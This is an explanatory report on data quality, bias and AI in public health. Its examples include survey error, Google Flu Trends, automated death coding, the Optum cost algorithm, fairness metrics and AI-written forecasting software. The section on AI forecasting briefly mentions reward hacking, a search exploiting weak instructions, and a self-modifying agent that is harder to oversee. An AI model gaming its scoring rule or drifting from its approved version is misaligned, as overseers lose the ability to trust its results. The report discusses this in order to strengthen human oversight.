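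The Facebook survey had about 250,000 responses (n) from a population of about 255 million (N), so the square root of (N − n)/n is about 32. With a standard deviation (σ) of 0.5, a correlation of only 0.0107 between responding and the outcome being measured gives an error of 17 percentage points.

A correlation that small sounds harmless. But suppose exactly half of adults were vaccinated and the survey put the figure at 67%. Then about 13 in every 10,000 vaccinated adults answered in a given week, compared with between 6 and 7 in every 10,000 unvaccinated adults. Vaccinated people were twice as likely to respond, and the correlation is tiny only because hardly anyone in either group did. (This treats the whole error as a matter of who answered, although some people may have answered wrongly.)

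If vaccinated people were still twice as likely to answer, a survey four times as big would have given the same wrong estimate of 67%, with half the margin of error. Bradley and colleagues calculate that in April 2021 the Facebook survey was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than ten people.

### Why checking the file would not have helped

A reviewer could have read all 250,000 answers without finding the problem, because the people whose answers would have revealed it were missing from the data. The usual remedy is to compare the sample with the census and give more weight to underrepresented groups. The Facebook survey did this for age and gender but not for education, and people without a college degree remained underrepresented by nearly 20 percentage points. The Household Pulse also weighted its answers by education and race, so it matched the country on those measures,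 but it still overestimated uptake by more than ten points.

The errors did not always cancel out when states were compared, though some users had hoped they would. In March 2021, the Facebook survey's ranking of states by vaccine uptake had a correlation of only 0.31 with CDC's ranking, where 1 would mean the same order. By May the correlation had risen to 0.78, even though the survey's national estimate had become less accurate. A health department that used the March ranking to decide where to send mobile clinics would have sent many of them to the wrong states.

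The error was discovered only because the CDC had an independent count. That count could also have been wrong, so Bradley and colleagues tested how much difference an error of up to 10% would make. A 10% undercount could explain less than half of a 17-point gap.

German surveys had similar errors. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 of them with a benchmark for vaccination among people aged 18 to 59. In 29 surveys, the difference was too large to attribute to chance, and 24 of those 29 overestimated uptake. The median error was 9.8 points. Small surveys can also be inaccurate. Of three other small or medium-sized US surveys that Bradley and colleagues examined, two missed the CDC figure.

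The Axios-Ipsos survey seems to have been more accurate mainly because of how its participants were recruited. When the researchers reweighted it using only age and gender, as in the Facebook survey, its error grew by just one point. Most outcomes have no official count to compare with, so an agency that relies on a big, convenient dataset should also pay for a small, careful sample. The county could also compare ambulance calls with emergency department visits and the medical examiner's records, because each source misses different people.

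### When to trust a feel for the data

Experienced staff sometimes suspect that figures are wrong before they can say why. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein, sets out two conditions for trusting such a hunch. The environment must be regular enough to offer reliable cues, and the person must have had enough practice and feedback to learn them. Kahneman had studied the mistakes of confident professionals, while Klein had studied fire commanders who made good decisions almost instantly, so they were surprised to agree.

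Nurses in neonatal intensive care meet both conditions. Some could tell that a baby was developing a dangerous infection before blood tests came back positive, although at first they couldn't explain how. Experts who make long-term political forecasts do not meet the conditions, and their forecasts were no better than those of untrained newspaper readers. Both groups may feel equally confident. Kahneman and Klein warn that confidence is a poor guide to accuracy because it often reflects how consistent the evidence is rather than how good it is.

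The same two conditions can help an agency decide whose judgment about data to rely on:

| Judgment | Regular environment? | Feedback? |
|---|---|---|
| Which code fits a familiar cause of death | Yes | Yes, if auditors return the mistakes |
| Whether a sudden spike is a reporting error | Mostly | Yes, a call to the hospital can settle it |
| Why people on a familiar street avoid calling ambulances | Mostly | Yes, from the residents |
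| Whether people who answered a survey resemble those who didn't | Varies by topic | Rarely, without an independent count |
| Whether a new data source will work in a pandemic | No | Only when one arrives |

The same person can be reliable on some questions and unreliable on others. Kahneman and Klein call this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the rule among professionals. Weather forecasters, for example, predict rain better than hail. An outreach worker's knowledge of six streets is good evidence about those streets but weak evidence about the rest of the county.

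Feedback can also mislead. Kahneman and Klein repeat the story of an early 20th-century doctor who correctly predicted which patients would develop typhoid, but who infected them by examining their tongues without washing hands in between. Outreach data carry a milder version of this risk. Workers who visit a neighbourhood will usually meet someone there who needs naloxone, which seems to confirm that they chose well even though they have learned nothing about the neighbourhoods they skipped.

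### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends failed even though its engineers made sensible judgments about their data. The article *Social media* describes how Google compared 50 million common searches with CDC figures on doctor visits for flu-like illness, and built its model from the 45 that matched best. Among so many searches, some were bound to match for reasons unrelated to flu. Searches about high school basketball matched well because the season overlaps with winter flu. The engineers removed irrelevant terms like these, and the ones they kept all appeared to concern flu or similar illnesses.

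Besides relevance, the model's accuracy depended on ill people continuing to search in the same way. The data covered only ordinary flu seasons, so they could not show whether people would do so. In spring 2009, a new strain, H1N1, started a pandemic. Cook, Conrad and colleagues (2011), in *Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States*, report that the correlation between the model's estimates and CDC's figures, which had been 0.91, fell to 0.29 between March and August. Almost half of the model's search volume concerned complications such as pneumonia and bronchitis, or their symptoms, and people searched for these less than the level of illness would have suggested. Searches for "symptoms of flu" still tracked the official figures closely.

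Google retrained the model with data from the first months of the pandemic, and its estimates matched CDC's figures well that autumn. But from August 2011 they were too high in 100 of 108 weeks, and in February 2013 they were more than double CDC's. CDC's figures from three weeks earlier would have been a better guide. One likely reason for the errors is that Google had changed its search engine to suggest related searches and possible diagnoses, which may have led more people to search for flu. Google stopped publishing the estimates in 2015.

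Google's engineers knew that basketball has nothing to do with flu, but nobody had experience of how people search during a pandemic, and reviewing the 45 terms more carefully would not have given them that experience. Regular comparison with CDC's figures revealed the problem, but it would have been more useful if Google had decided beforehand how large a gap would make it withdraw the estimates. An agency that depends on a company's data should also ask for notice when the company changes its product.

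Search data can still be useful alongside official figures. *Accurate estimation of influenza epidemics using Google search data via ARGO* (Yang, Santillana and Kou) describes a later model that combines the two.

### How MedCoder divides the work

Coding death certificates suits automation much better. The same causes come up again and again, and experts can usually agree on the right code. Since June 2022 NCHS has used a program called MedCoder to code every US death, and it works in stages:

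1. A doctor, medical examiner or coroner describes in words the chain of events that led to the death, along with any conditions that contributed to it.
2. MedCoder corrects spelling and recognises different terms for the same thing. It also picks out the names of drugs.
3. A machine-learning model assigns ICD-10 codes to common causes. It learned from about a decade of death records that already had codes.
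4. An older program called ACME applies fixed rules to choose the underlying cause, the one that started the chain.
5. MedCoder rejects complex causes, and ones that it often miscodes, and sends them to human coders.

CDC's *MedCoder* describes most of this design, and the last step is a form of abstention. The software rejects a case when its confidence is low, and it also rejects causes with a record of errors. The second check partly protects against errors made with high confidence, but only the kinds that somebody has already found.

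In Popular Science's *Machine learning is finally helping us track COVID deaths faster*, Anderson gives an example of the improvement. If a doctor wrote "Delta variant" as the cause of death, the old system couldn't find the term in its dictionary and passed the certificate to a person. MedCoder codes the term as COVID-19.

*MedCoder*, an entry in the US health department's list of its AI systems, reports that the share of deaths coded automatically rose from 70–75% to over 85%. CDC's *A Timelier Understanding of Death* puts it at nearly 90%. Automatic coding takes less than a day, compared with one to two weeks for records that need a person. If 15% of the roughly 3.1 million deaths a year need a person, human coders handle about 465,000 records annually.

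These figures measure labour saved, not accuracy. HHS describes the automatic codes as accurate but gives no error rate, and a program could raise its automatic share by rejecting fewer doubtful cases. Having human coders recode a random sample of the automatically coded cases, without seeing the software's answers, would show whether that had happened.

An overall rate can also hide the cases that matter most. In 2018 the old system automatically coded 79% of all death records but only 33% of those for drug overdoses, according to the National Center for Health Statistics. People following the overdose epidemic, a national priority at the time, therefore had to wait longest for data. An agency should check the share of records coded automatically and the error rate separately for each cause of death it cares about.

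People also did a great deal of work before the software coded anything. Human coders sometimes read the same certificate differently, so NCHS had to settle which reading was right before it could train the model, and this took much more effort than expected. If the experts had chosen the wrong reading, MedCoder would have repeated the mistake nationwide. NCHS also had no standard list of illegal drugs to use, so it built its own, including the misspellings that appear on certificates. Staff wrote rules for context so that "antibiotic-resistant" would not count as a mention of a drug, and a forensic toxicologist now reviews possible new drug names.

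HHS classes MedCoder as neither "rights-impacting" nor "safety-impacting". That seems fair for any one death certificate, since a wrong code doesn't change how anybody is treated. But the totals influence where money and staff go, so a consistent error could do harm without affecting any identifiable person.

Accurate coding can't correct errors in a death certificate. Forensic Magazine's *Study* reports on research that used machine learning to estimate that 19% more COVID-19 deaths occurred than official records show. If a coroner wrote "heart failure" and never mentioned the virus, both MedCoder and a human coder would correctly code heart failure. Better training for the people who fill in certificates would reduce these errors more than another review of the codes.

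### Ranking unusual data for reviewers

The Delphi group at Carnegie Mellon University, which also ran the Facebook survey, collects up to 5 million data points a day on cases, hospital admissions, deaths and other measures. It has to spot problems across all of these figures, whereas MedCoder handles one record at a time. When a figure jumps suddenly, three reviewers have to work out whether an outbreak is starting or a hospital has made a reporting error.

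*An AI-Based Public Health Data Monitoring System* (Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, 2025) describes a group that first tried software that raised an alert whenever a figure crossed a threshold. The software produced tens of thousands of alerts a day. When a day's alerts looked dull, reviewers couldn't tell whether nothing was happening or somebody had set the thresholds badly. They gave up on the alerts and searched the data by hand, guided by intuition and the news, so they missed important events, especially in smaller places.

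Full automation was not acceptable either. The five public health departments and other users of the group's data who were interviewed wanted a person to verify every output, partly because of liability. A person could also supply context. For example, hospital admissions might jump because of a new rule about how to record them, and software could take several days to adapt.

The system they built ranks the data instead. Reviewers and engineers help define what to expect from each data stream, and the software scores each new figure by how far it departs from that. Reviewers start at the top of the list. They can compare each item with neighbouring areas and the whole state or country, then record the type of event and its severity. They stop when the items no longer seem worth the time.

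Joshi, Gormley and colleagues, in *Reducing Alert Fatigue Through AI Ranking*, tested the ranking system in daily use for three months, adding filters, summary maps and a display of revised data one after another. Reviewers recorded 54 times as many events per minute as they had with the manual dashboard, and five times as many as with an early prototype of the ranking. They recorded up to 49 events in a session, compared with the one or two they had typically found with the dashboard.

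The figure of 54 is relative to searching by hand, not to a well-tuned alert system, and some of the gain came from spending less time on scrolling, sorting and paperwork. There were only three reviewers and no separate comparison group. Reviewers never went back to correct an event they had recorded, which Joshi and colleagues take as a sign of quality, but they may not have noticed their mistakes. Better evidence that the reviewers added something is that in about 14% of events, the software had pointed to a figure near the real source of the problem rather than to the source itself.

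The main weakness is that reviewers never see some events. Joshi and colleagues think that events missing from the part of the list reviewers read were far more common than events they misjudged. The ranking may also anchor reviewers, so that they stop for the day after seeing a few dull items at the top.

Checking a random sample of the unread data would be of limited help. If reviewers looked at 300 random points and found no events, up to 1% of the points, or 50,000 out of 5 million, could still contain events. Looking where misses are likely would work better. The software could show the highest-ranked item from a different group of small counties each day, whatever its place in the national list. Staff could also insert artificial outbreaks into a test copy of the data to see how far down the list those outbreaks rank.

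### Dividing up the data work

| Task | Who does it | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Correcting spelling, removing duplicates, matching addresses | Software | A sample of the records it changed or discarded |
| Coding common, clearly described cases | Software | A random sample, with error rates for each important cause |
| Coding complex or often-miscoded cases | Trained coders | Whether two coders agree |
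| Finding unusual figures | Software ranks them and a reviewer interprets them | Small areas and items low on the list |
| Excluding records | Software, using a rule an epidemiologist has approved | Which groups and places the rule removes |
| Choosing sources and case definitions | An epidemiologist | An independent count or a small, careful survey |
| Collecting or linking sensitive data | The health officer, with advice from a privacy officer | Who has access, and any new use |

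Software can work alone on tasks where a person could later look at a record and tell whether the result was right. Checking a record this way can't show whether a choice about sources, definitions or sensitive data was right, and a mistake in any of these choices affects every record that follows.

The people who make these choices should consult others first. The health departments that Delphi interviewed worried that AI would overlook their regions, because older methods had worked badly for places with small numbers. NCHS held two meetings with outside experts and users of its data to discuss which drug details to extract from death certificates and how to classify them. Both groups mainly consulted people who work with the data, but the people the records describe are more likely to know why a record is missing.

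In the county, that means people who use drugs, bereaved families, outreach workers and ambulance crews. The county should ask them why overdoses might go unreported, to find reasons it hasn't thought of, and then look for evidence. It could ask who is missing from the ambulance data, which records they would not want the police to see, and what would make them stop calling for help. A dozen volunteers are no more representative than a Facebook survey, so the county shouldn't use their answers to estimate how many overdoses go unreported.

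Collecting data can change what people do. If residents hear that emergency calls feed a map of drug use, some may stop calling. The model would then show fewer overdoses in their neighbourhood, while more people there might die. No check on the finished dataset could distinguish this from a real fall in overdoses, so the county needs to consider the risk before it starts collecting, and the health officer should be ready to leave out a useful source.

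## Training the model and recognising bias

Once the county has chosen which records to use, software can now do most of the training, including writing the code. People still have to decide what the model should predict, how much worse one kind of mistake is than another, and which groups to compare. These choices are easy to get wrong. In one American case, a company's choice of what to predict looked reasonable but more than halved the share of Black patients among those picked for extra help.

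### Choices that software can make

A model's **architecture** is its basic mathematical form, such as a set of decision trees or a neural network. **Tuning** means adjusting its settings, such as the number of trees. Campbell describes two common faults that developers try to avoid at this stage. An overfitted model has learned the quirks of its training data, so a flu model that reproduces every detail of past seasons may predict poorly in a new pandemic. An underfitted model is too simple, like one that predicts hospital admissions using only the previous day's cases, without accounting for vaccination or the time of year.

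Both faults show up as errors on data the model has not seen, so software can try hundreds of versions and keep the best. Expert opinion about architecture adds little. *A Decade of CDC FluSight Influenza Forecasting* found that no single type of model consistently outperformed the others, although ensembles, which combine several models' forecasts, did better overall.

A simple way to recognise a technical choice is to ask whether running both versions would settle the disagreement. Two analysts who disagree about whether to use 200 trees or 500 can try both. Running both versions would probably not settle whether to predict overdose deaths or ambulance call-outs, because each would do better on its own target.

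### An algorithm that predicted cost

Many American health systems run care management programmes, which give patients with complex illnesses extra help, such as dedicated nurses and more appointments. The programmes are expensive, so health systems use software to pick out the patients who seem to need them most. By industry estimates, tools of this kind score about 200 million Americans a year. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined one widely used product, developed by the health company Optum.

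The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients at a large academic hospital. The hospital automatically put forward patients whose scores were in the top 3%, and asked doctors to consider anyone else above the 55th percentile. The software did not use race, but at the cutoff for the top group, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic illnesses, compared with 3.8 for white patients with the same score. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than white patients with similar scores.

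The cause was the software's target, also called its label. The programme aimed to help people with the greatest health needs, but the software predicted how much each patient's care would cost. Cost was a **proxy label**, a measurable quantity that stands in for the one that matters. Insurers record cost for everyone, and sicker people usually cost more, but Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so the researchers considered other possible explanations, including transport, childcare, distrust of the health system and discrimination by doctors. Because the software predicted cost, it gave lower scores to people who were ill but had received less care.

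The software predicted cost well. At the median score, care for Black patients later cost $5,147 and care for white patients cost $4,995. A fairness check that compared predicted cost with actual cost would have shown almost nothing wrong. The researchers discovered the problem because they also had diagnoses and laboratory results, so they could compare the scores with patients' health.

A simulation estimated the effect by replacing healthier white patients just above the cutoff with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients on either side were equally ill. This raised the Black share of the top group from 17.7% to 46.5%.

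The researchers also trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. The table shows what each model's top 3% of patients accounted for.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
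| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The cost model was best at predicting costs, and the health model was best at predicting illness. All three models were reasonably accurate, but the Black share of the top group was nearly twice as high with the health model as with the cost model. The right label depends on what the programme is for, so accuracy scores can't determine it. Predicting cost is defensible if a health system mainly wants to save money, though Obermeyer and colleagues point out that these programmes mostly work by preventing emergencies, which would favour predicting avoidable cost.

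### What happened next

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own data for about 3.7 million patients and got the same result, finding that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients with the same scores. The researchers then worked with the company to replace the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758, with the same inputs and training process. When the paper came out, they were still working on a version for general use.

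New York's financial and health regulators told Optum's parent company, UnitedHealth Group, to stop using the algorithm or provide evidence against the findings, according to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*. UnitedHealth said the model was "highly predictive of cost", which was true but did not answer the criticism. It also said the score was only one of the things health systems should consider, and that the most important was the doctor's knowledge of the patient.

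A federal rule published in the Federal Register (2024) includes a section on discrimination through "patient care decision support tools". The National Health Law Program's *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms* calls the section a strong step, but says its effect will depend on how much effort regulators expect organisations to put into finding discriminatory tools. A court has since struck down parts of the rule, but IFEBP's *HHS Vacates Certain Provisions of the 2024 Nondiscrimination in Health Programs* (2026) says those parts concerned gender identity, so the section on decision tools appears to stand. That section probably wouldn't cover the county's overdose model, which ranks neighbourhoods and does not guide any patient's care.

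### Whether people notice

UnitedHealth's point about doctors can be checked against the hospital's records. Of the patients who enrolled in the programme, 19.2% were Black. If the hospital had picked patients at random from among those with similar scores, the figure would have been 18.3%, and the difference is small enough to be due to chance. If it had picked the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions from the same score bands, the figure would have been 26.9%. Doctors therefore corrected very little of the bias, although eligibility rules and other administrative factors also affected who enrolled.

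The doctors, like other reviewers who see one case at a time, were badly placed to detect a pattern across thousands of patients. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes the same difficulty with the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns hospital staff of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted the model before anyone had evaluated it independently. A study of 38,455 hospital stays later found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Staff had been using it routinely without recognising how badly it performed.

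These are cases from working hospitals, not controlled experiments on whether people can spot biased training data. But inspecting the training data would probably have helped even less than reviewing patients because, as with the large vaccination surveys, the problem was not visible in any single record. The fault lay in using cost to measure need, so every recorded cost could have been correct.

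Counting the people from each group in the data can also give false reassurance. *Teaching AI, teaching bias* (Dietrich, Czok and Ilskens, 2026) cites a study of heart disease prediction in which the models put women at a disadvantage, even though women made up 64.5% of the 109,490 people in the development data.

A subgroup test is much more likely to find this kind of bias. The county could run one in four steps:

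1. Choose the groups to compare, such as neighbourhoods with many recent immigrants and neighbourhoods with few.
2. Choose an outcome that is closer to what matters than the label is. If the model predicts ambulance call-outs, this could be overdose deaths from the medical examiner's records.
3. Sort the neighbourhoods into bands with similar scores.
4. Compare the outcome between groups within each band.

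If immigrant neighbourhoods have more deaths than others with the same score, call-outs probably understate their need. The county might have to combine several years of data to check this, because with 100 neighbourhoods in each group, four deaths in one and eight in the other could easily be chance.

*Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* describes AEquity, a subgroup measure meant to work with less data. The researchers applied it to the cost case using 1,024 patient records balanced by race, about 3% of those available, and report that it could identify the least biased of the three labels. Being able to do this with so few records would help small health departments, but the researchers already knew which label was the problem. A tool like this can only compare labels that people have thought of and collected, for groups they have named.

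Developers don't seem to look for bias very often. In *Machine Learning Applications in Population and Public Health*, Pinto, Birdi and colleagues reviewed studies that used machine learning on chronic diseases. They found that few tried to reduce bias, and most of those that did considered only sex. In a second review, nine of 20 studies on risk factors for these diseases mentioned algorithmic bias, generally superficially. Pinto and colleagues recommend that disadvantaged communities help to choose labels and inputs. For example, a patient who had missed appointments because they couldn't afford the bus could have explained why low healthcare spending doesn't reliably indicate good health.

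### Whether to use race as an input

Leaving race out of the cost model did not make it fair, and sometimes including race makes a model fairer. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* tested a risk score on data in which family history was recorded less completely for Black participants. The version without race underestimated their risk. Adding race raised the Black share of the higher-risk half from 66.1% to 74.4%. The paper also notes concerns that in other settings such adjustments could move Black patients into lower-risk groups, causing them to lose access to screening.

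The effect of an input also depends on the label. *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* returns to the cost case to examine how the choice of inputs affects who gets selected. Suppose a model uses each patient's distance from the nearest clinic. People who live far away may receive less care and cost less, so a model trained on cost would lower their scores, while one trained on illness might raise them. It therefore makes sense to choose the label before testing the inputs. Software can calculate how adding race would change the scores, but the county's health officer should decide whether to include it, after taking legal advice and hearing from the people affected.

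### Fairness measures that conflict

Even with a good label, a model can be fair by one measure and unfair by another. Suppose a health department uses a model to find residents who will need help in a heatwave, and sends a nurse to everyone it flags. The model performs as follows in two districts:

| | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Residents | 3,000 | 1,000 |
| Residents who need help | 300 (10%) | 300 (30%) |
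| Residents flagged | 350 | 350 |
| Flagged residents who need help | 210 | 210 |
| Flagged residents who don't | 140 | 140 |
| All residents who don't need help | 2,700 | 700 |
| **Positive predictive value** | **60%** | **60%** |
| **False negative rate** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **False positive rate** | **5.2%** | **20%** |

The **false negative rate** (FNR) is the share of people in need whom the model misses, and the **false positive rate** (FPR) is the share of people not in need whom it flags. A flag is equally reliable in both districts, and people in need are equally likely to get a visit. But a resident who doesn't need help is almost four times as likely to be flagged in District B, because the model makes 140 false flags in each district and District B has far fewer people who don't need help.

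This follows from a formula in which p is the prevalence, the share of residents in need, and PPV is the positive predictive value:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

The model correctly flags a share p × (1 − FNR) of all residents. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV false ones, which here is 40/60, or two false flags for every three correct ones. Multiplying the share by this ratio gives the false flags as a share of all residents, and dividing the result by 1 − p gives them as a share of residents who don't need help.

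If two districts have the same positive predictive value and false negative rate but different prevalence, their false positive rates must differ, except in extreme cases such as a model that produces no false positives. Better programming can reduce all the errors, but an imperfect model can't make all three measures equal across the districts.

The department could equalise the false positive rates by changing the threshold in either district, but neither change would help District B much. Raising the threshold in District B until the rate there fell to 5.2% would cut unnecessary visits from 140 to 36, but the department would also miss more people in need. If it found 120 of them instead of 210, another 90 would go through the heatwave without a visit. Lowering the threshold in District A would send nurses to 540 people there who didn't need them.

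For home visits, as for naloxone outreach, a missed case does more harm than a wasted trip, so equal false negative rates seem more important. For isolation orders, there would be a stronger case for equal false positive rates, since healthy residents of District B would otherwise face almost four times the risk of wrongful confinement. Equal PPV matters when staff need to know that a flag is equally likely to be correct in every district.

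Another measure, demographic parity, requires the model to flag the same share of residents in each group. The model now flags 12% of residents in District A and 35% in District B. Demographic parity is a poor choice here because equalising those shares would move visits away from District B, where need is three times as common.

A data scientist can calculate all of this, but the choice depends on who should bear the harm from mistakes. Dietrich and colleagues say that technical methods alone cannot determine which distribution of benefits and burdens is acceptable. Campbell suggests setting a minimum level of performance for every group. The county could require the model to find at least 65% of the people in need in every district, though a person would have to choose that figure. This minimum would protect the worst-served district without making the model perform worse in another just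 to equalise them.

All these measures also depend on the label. If District A's need looks low because its residents avoid doctors, its recorded prevalence is wrong, and so is every rate calculated from it.

### AI that writes forecasting models

Until recently, experts spent weeks or months writing and refining a forecasting model. *An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (Aygün, Belyaeva et al., 2025) describes a Google system called ERA that does much of this in hours or days. People give ERA a description of the task, some data and a scoring rule. A large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, writes a program, and the system runs and scores it. The model then rewrites the program to try to improve the score.

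ERA keeps every program it has tried and chooses which to rewrite next by giving each a priority:

priority = rank + c × (1/n) × √N/(1 + v)

Programs that scored well rank higher. The second term is a bonus for less-explored programs. This bonus depends on the number of programs so far (n), visits to all programs (N), visits to this one (v) and a constant (c) that sets how strongly the search favours less-explored programs. If one line of work stops improving, ERA can return to an older program and try something else.

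In one test, ERA forecast COVID-19 hospital admissions in 52 US states and territories. The CDC collects weekly forecasts from dozens of expert teams and combines them into an ensemble that is hard to beat. For each period of the 2024–25 season, ERA searched through 2,000 programs, chose one using the previous six weeks of data, and forecast admissions for the current week and the next three.

The scoring rule was the weighted interval score, which combines the error of a forecast's central estimate with scores for many ranges. Lower scores are better. For a range meant to contain the true number 80% of the time, the score is the width of the range plus ten times the distance by which the true number falls outside it. If the range is 100 to 150 admissions and the true number is 170, the score is 50 + 10 × 20 = 250. ERA averaged 25.9 and CDC's ensemble 29.1, an apparent improvement of 11%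 for ERA.

Almost all of the improvement came from a mistake in the test. Hospitals often correct their figures weeks later. The teams in CDC's ensemble had to use the first, unreliable figures, while ERA used the corrected figures available in May 2025, after the season was over. Bracher and Funk (2026), in *Information leakage from data revisions in retrospective forecasts*, sorted the forecasts by how much the latest figure was later revised. ERA and the ensemble performed equally well where the figure had changed by 1% or less, but ERA did 31% better where it had changed by more than 25%. Nine of the 1,430 combinations of place and week accounted for 20% of the total gain.

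Aygün and colleagues had mentioned in their methods that they ignored such differences, but they had not measured the effect. ERA scored every program on the same corrected data, so it could not have found the problem by searching. Finding it required people who knew how hospital reporting works.

The next version passed a much better test, in which forecasts were submitted in real time during the 2025–26 season, before anyone knew the outcomes. In *Prospective multi-pathogen disease forecasting using autonomous LLM-guided tree search*, Martinson, Brenner and colleagues (2026) report that their ensemble of AI-written models matched or beat CDC's ensembles for flu, COVID-19 and respiratory syncytial virus (RSV), a common cause of chest infections in babies. Bracher and Funk, who had criticised the earlier result, call this performance convincing and report that the system topped the rankings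 for all three diseases. CDC's *Flu Hospital Admissions as of February 11, 2026* (2026) lists Google's model among the contributors to its national flu forecasts.

Other systems automate more of the work. *EpidemIQs* (2025) describes a team of AI agents that reads the literature, builds an epidemic model, runs simulations and writes a paper, at an average cost of $1.57 per study. *EpiGuard* (2026) describes an agent that chooses from a pool of forecasting models and turns its successful runs into procedures that it reuses and refines. In one case study, it forecast a rise in cyclosporiasis, an intestinal infection, before the official outbreak notice, but a single outbreak is weak evidence. A system that keeps changing its own procedures is also harder to oversee, because the version in use may differ from the one that somebody approved.

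### What to fix before the search starts

An AI that tries thousands of programs will exploit any weakness in the instructions, so people have to set a few things carefully beforehand.

A system like ERA would have improved the cost model's predictions of cost without removing the bias. Choosing a good target label matters more when the search is more powerful.

The weighted interval score measures error in numbers of admissions, so a 10% error in California affects the average far more than a 10% error in Wyoming. On a logarithmic scale, the two errors would count about equally. Martinson and colleagues found that scoring on a log scale also prevented reward hacking, in which a system gets a good score in a way its designers didn't intend. The usual score also penalises forecasts equally for being too high or too low, although a hospital might much prefer empty beds to a shortage. An agency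 with that preference should use a scoring rule that penalises low forecasts more heavily.

When software tries 2,000 programs, the best score is partly luck. If the programs were all equally good and their scores varied independently by chance, with a standard deviation of one point, the winner would score about 3.4 points above average. Only held-out data, which played no part in the search, can show how much of the lead is real. Someone also has to make sure the test uses only the figures forecasters would have had at the time. A live trial uses those figures automatically, but it takes a season.

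ERA's developers replaced missing hospital figures with zeros so that the programs would run. A missing report doesn't mean that a hospital had no admissions, so developers should get an epidemiologist's approval before using any rule that treats the two alike.

The AI should not be able to change any of these settings. An analyst can read just the program the agency plans to use, rather than all 2,000, and check that it does what its description says.

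### How much oversight each choice needs

| Choice | Degree of oversight | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Architecture and tuning | Software chooses, and an analyst checks the final result | Tests on new data reveal a bad choice |
| Program code | Software may write it, and an analyst reads the final version | A good score can hide misuse of the data |
| Label | The health officer decides before training, with residents and outreach workers | A model can predict the wrong thing accurately |
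| Inputs | An analyst tests them, and the health officer approves sensitive ones such as race | The same input can help or harm a group |
| Scoring rule | The health officer decides, using worked examples from an analyst | It sets which mistakes and places count most |
| Groups and fairness measure | The health officer decides with a community board, before seeing results | The measures conflict, and people could pick a flattering one afterwards |
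| Held-out data | An analyst who did not build the model selects and locks them | A leak makes every version look better |
| Subgroup tests | Software calculates them, and an epidemiologist investigates any gap | A gap may reflect bias, chance or a real difference |

Campbell recommends paying the members of community boards and giving them real power over decisions. That matters most when choosing the label and the fairness measure, because experts have no special claim to be right about either. In the European experiment, bankers and recruiters kept using a discriminatory AI after being warned about it. They might have done better if someone had set the fairness rules before they started.

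None of this takes much staff time. The county would need a few meetings when it first builds the model, whereas it would have to check 135 flagged neighbourhoods every six months. It could retrain the model on new records without further meetings, as long as the label, scoring rule and fairness measure stayed the same. If a developer wanted to replace deaths with ambulance call-outs as the label because the model would score better, the health officer would have to approve the change first.

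## Evaluating the model and checking its explanations

Once the county has trained its model with an approved label and scoring rule, it has to find out whether the model works. A model that scores well on old data may still fail in a different place or for some groups of people, or it may predict deaths accurately without helping anyone prevent them. An agency can look for these problems in stages, starting with tests that put nobody at risk.

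| Stage | What it can show | What a person decides |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out test | Whether the model predicts cases it hasn't seen | The passing score, before the results come in |
| Test in another place | Whether it relies on quirks of the original data | Which place is different enough to be a fair test |
| Subgroup results | Whether a good average hides a bad result | Which groups to check, and the worst acceptable result |
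| Silent trial | How accurate it is on live local data, and how many alerts it would send | How long to wait before using it |
| Limited launch | Whether using it improves health | Who gets it first |
| Monitoring | Whether it has got worse | Which result will switch it off |

### Testing on data the model has not seen

In the county's test on past data, the model found 40 of the 50 neighbourhoods with an overdose death, or 80%. With only 50 neighbourhoods, its true sensitivity could plausibly be as low as 67% or as high as 89%. If the health officer had set the passing score at 75%, the model would have passed, but the county couldn't be confident that it would reach 75% next year. The officer should also decide beforehand how sure the county needs to be that the model will meet the passing score. Testing on several past periods would narrow the range.

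Held-out records usually come from the same source as the training data and share its quirks, so a model can do well on them and much worse elsewhere. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* (DeGrave, Janizek and Lee, 2020) gives an example. Early in the pandemic, several research groups reported that AI could accurately detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays, but they had taken their positive and negative images from different collections. DeGrave and colleagues trained models in the same way, with 408 positive images from scientific papers and websites and about 112,000 negative ones from a single American hospital. The models did well on held-out images from those two collections but lost half their performance on images from Spain.

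The most likely explanation was that the models had learned to tell the collections apart. DeGrave and colleagues also tested other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem. The drop remained when they counted a Spanish image as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of the disease, so it wasn't due to infected people with normal-looking lungs. Models trained on the Spanish images also did badly elsewhere, even though those images all came from one region.

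A model can pass a test on data from another site and still rely on a shortcut. For example, software can tell a patient's sex from a chest X-ray. If men make up more of the positive cases at both the original site and the test site, a model that partly detects men will look accurate at both.

Subgroup tests can catch some of these shortcuts if somebody thinks to test the right group. Doctors treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, which is visible on an X-ray, so a model may learn to look for the drain. It would then be best at finding patients who are already being treated. In *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images* (2022), performance fell when the researchers left out the images with drains.

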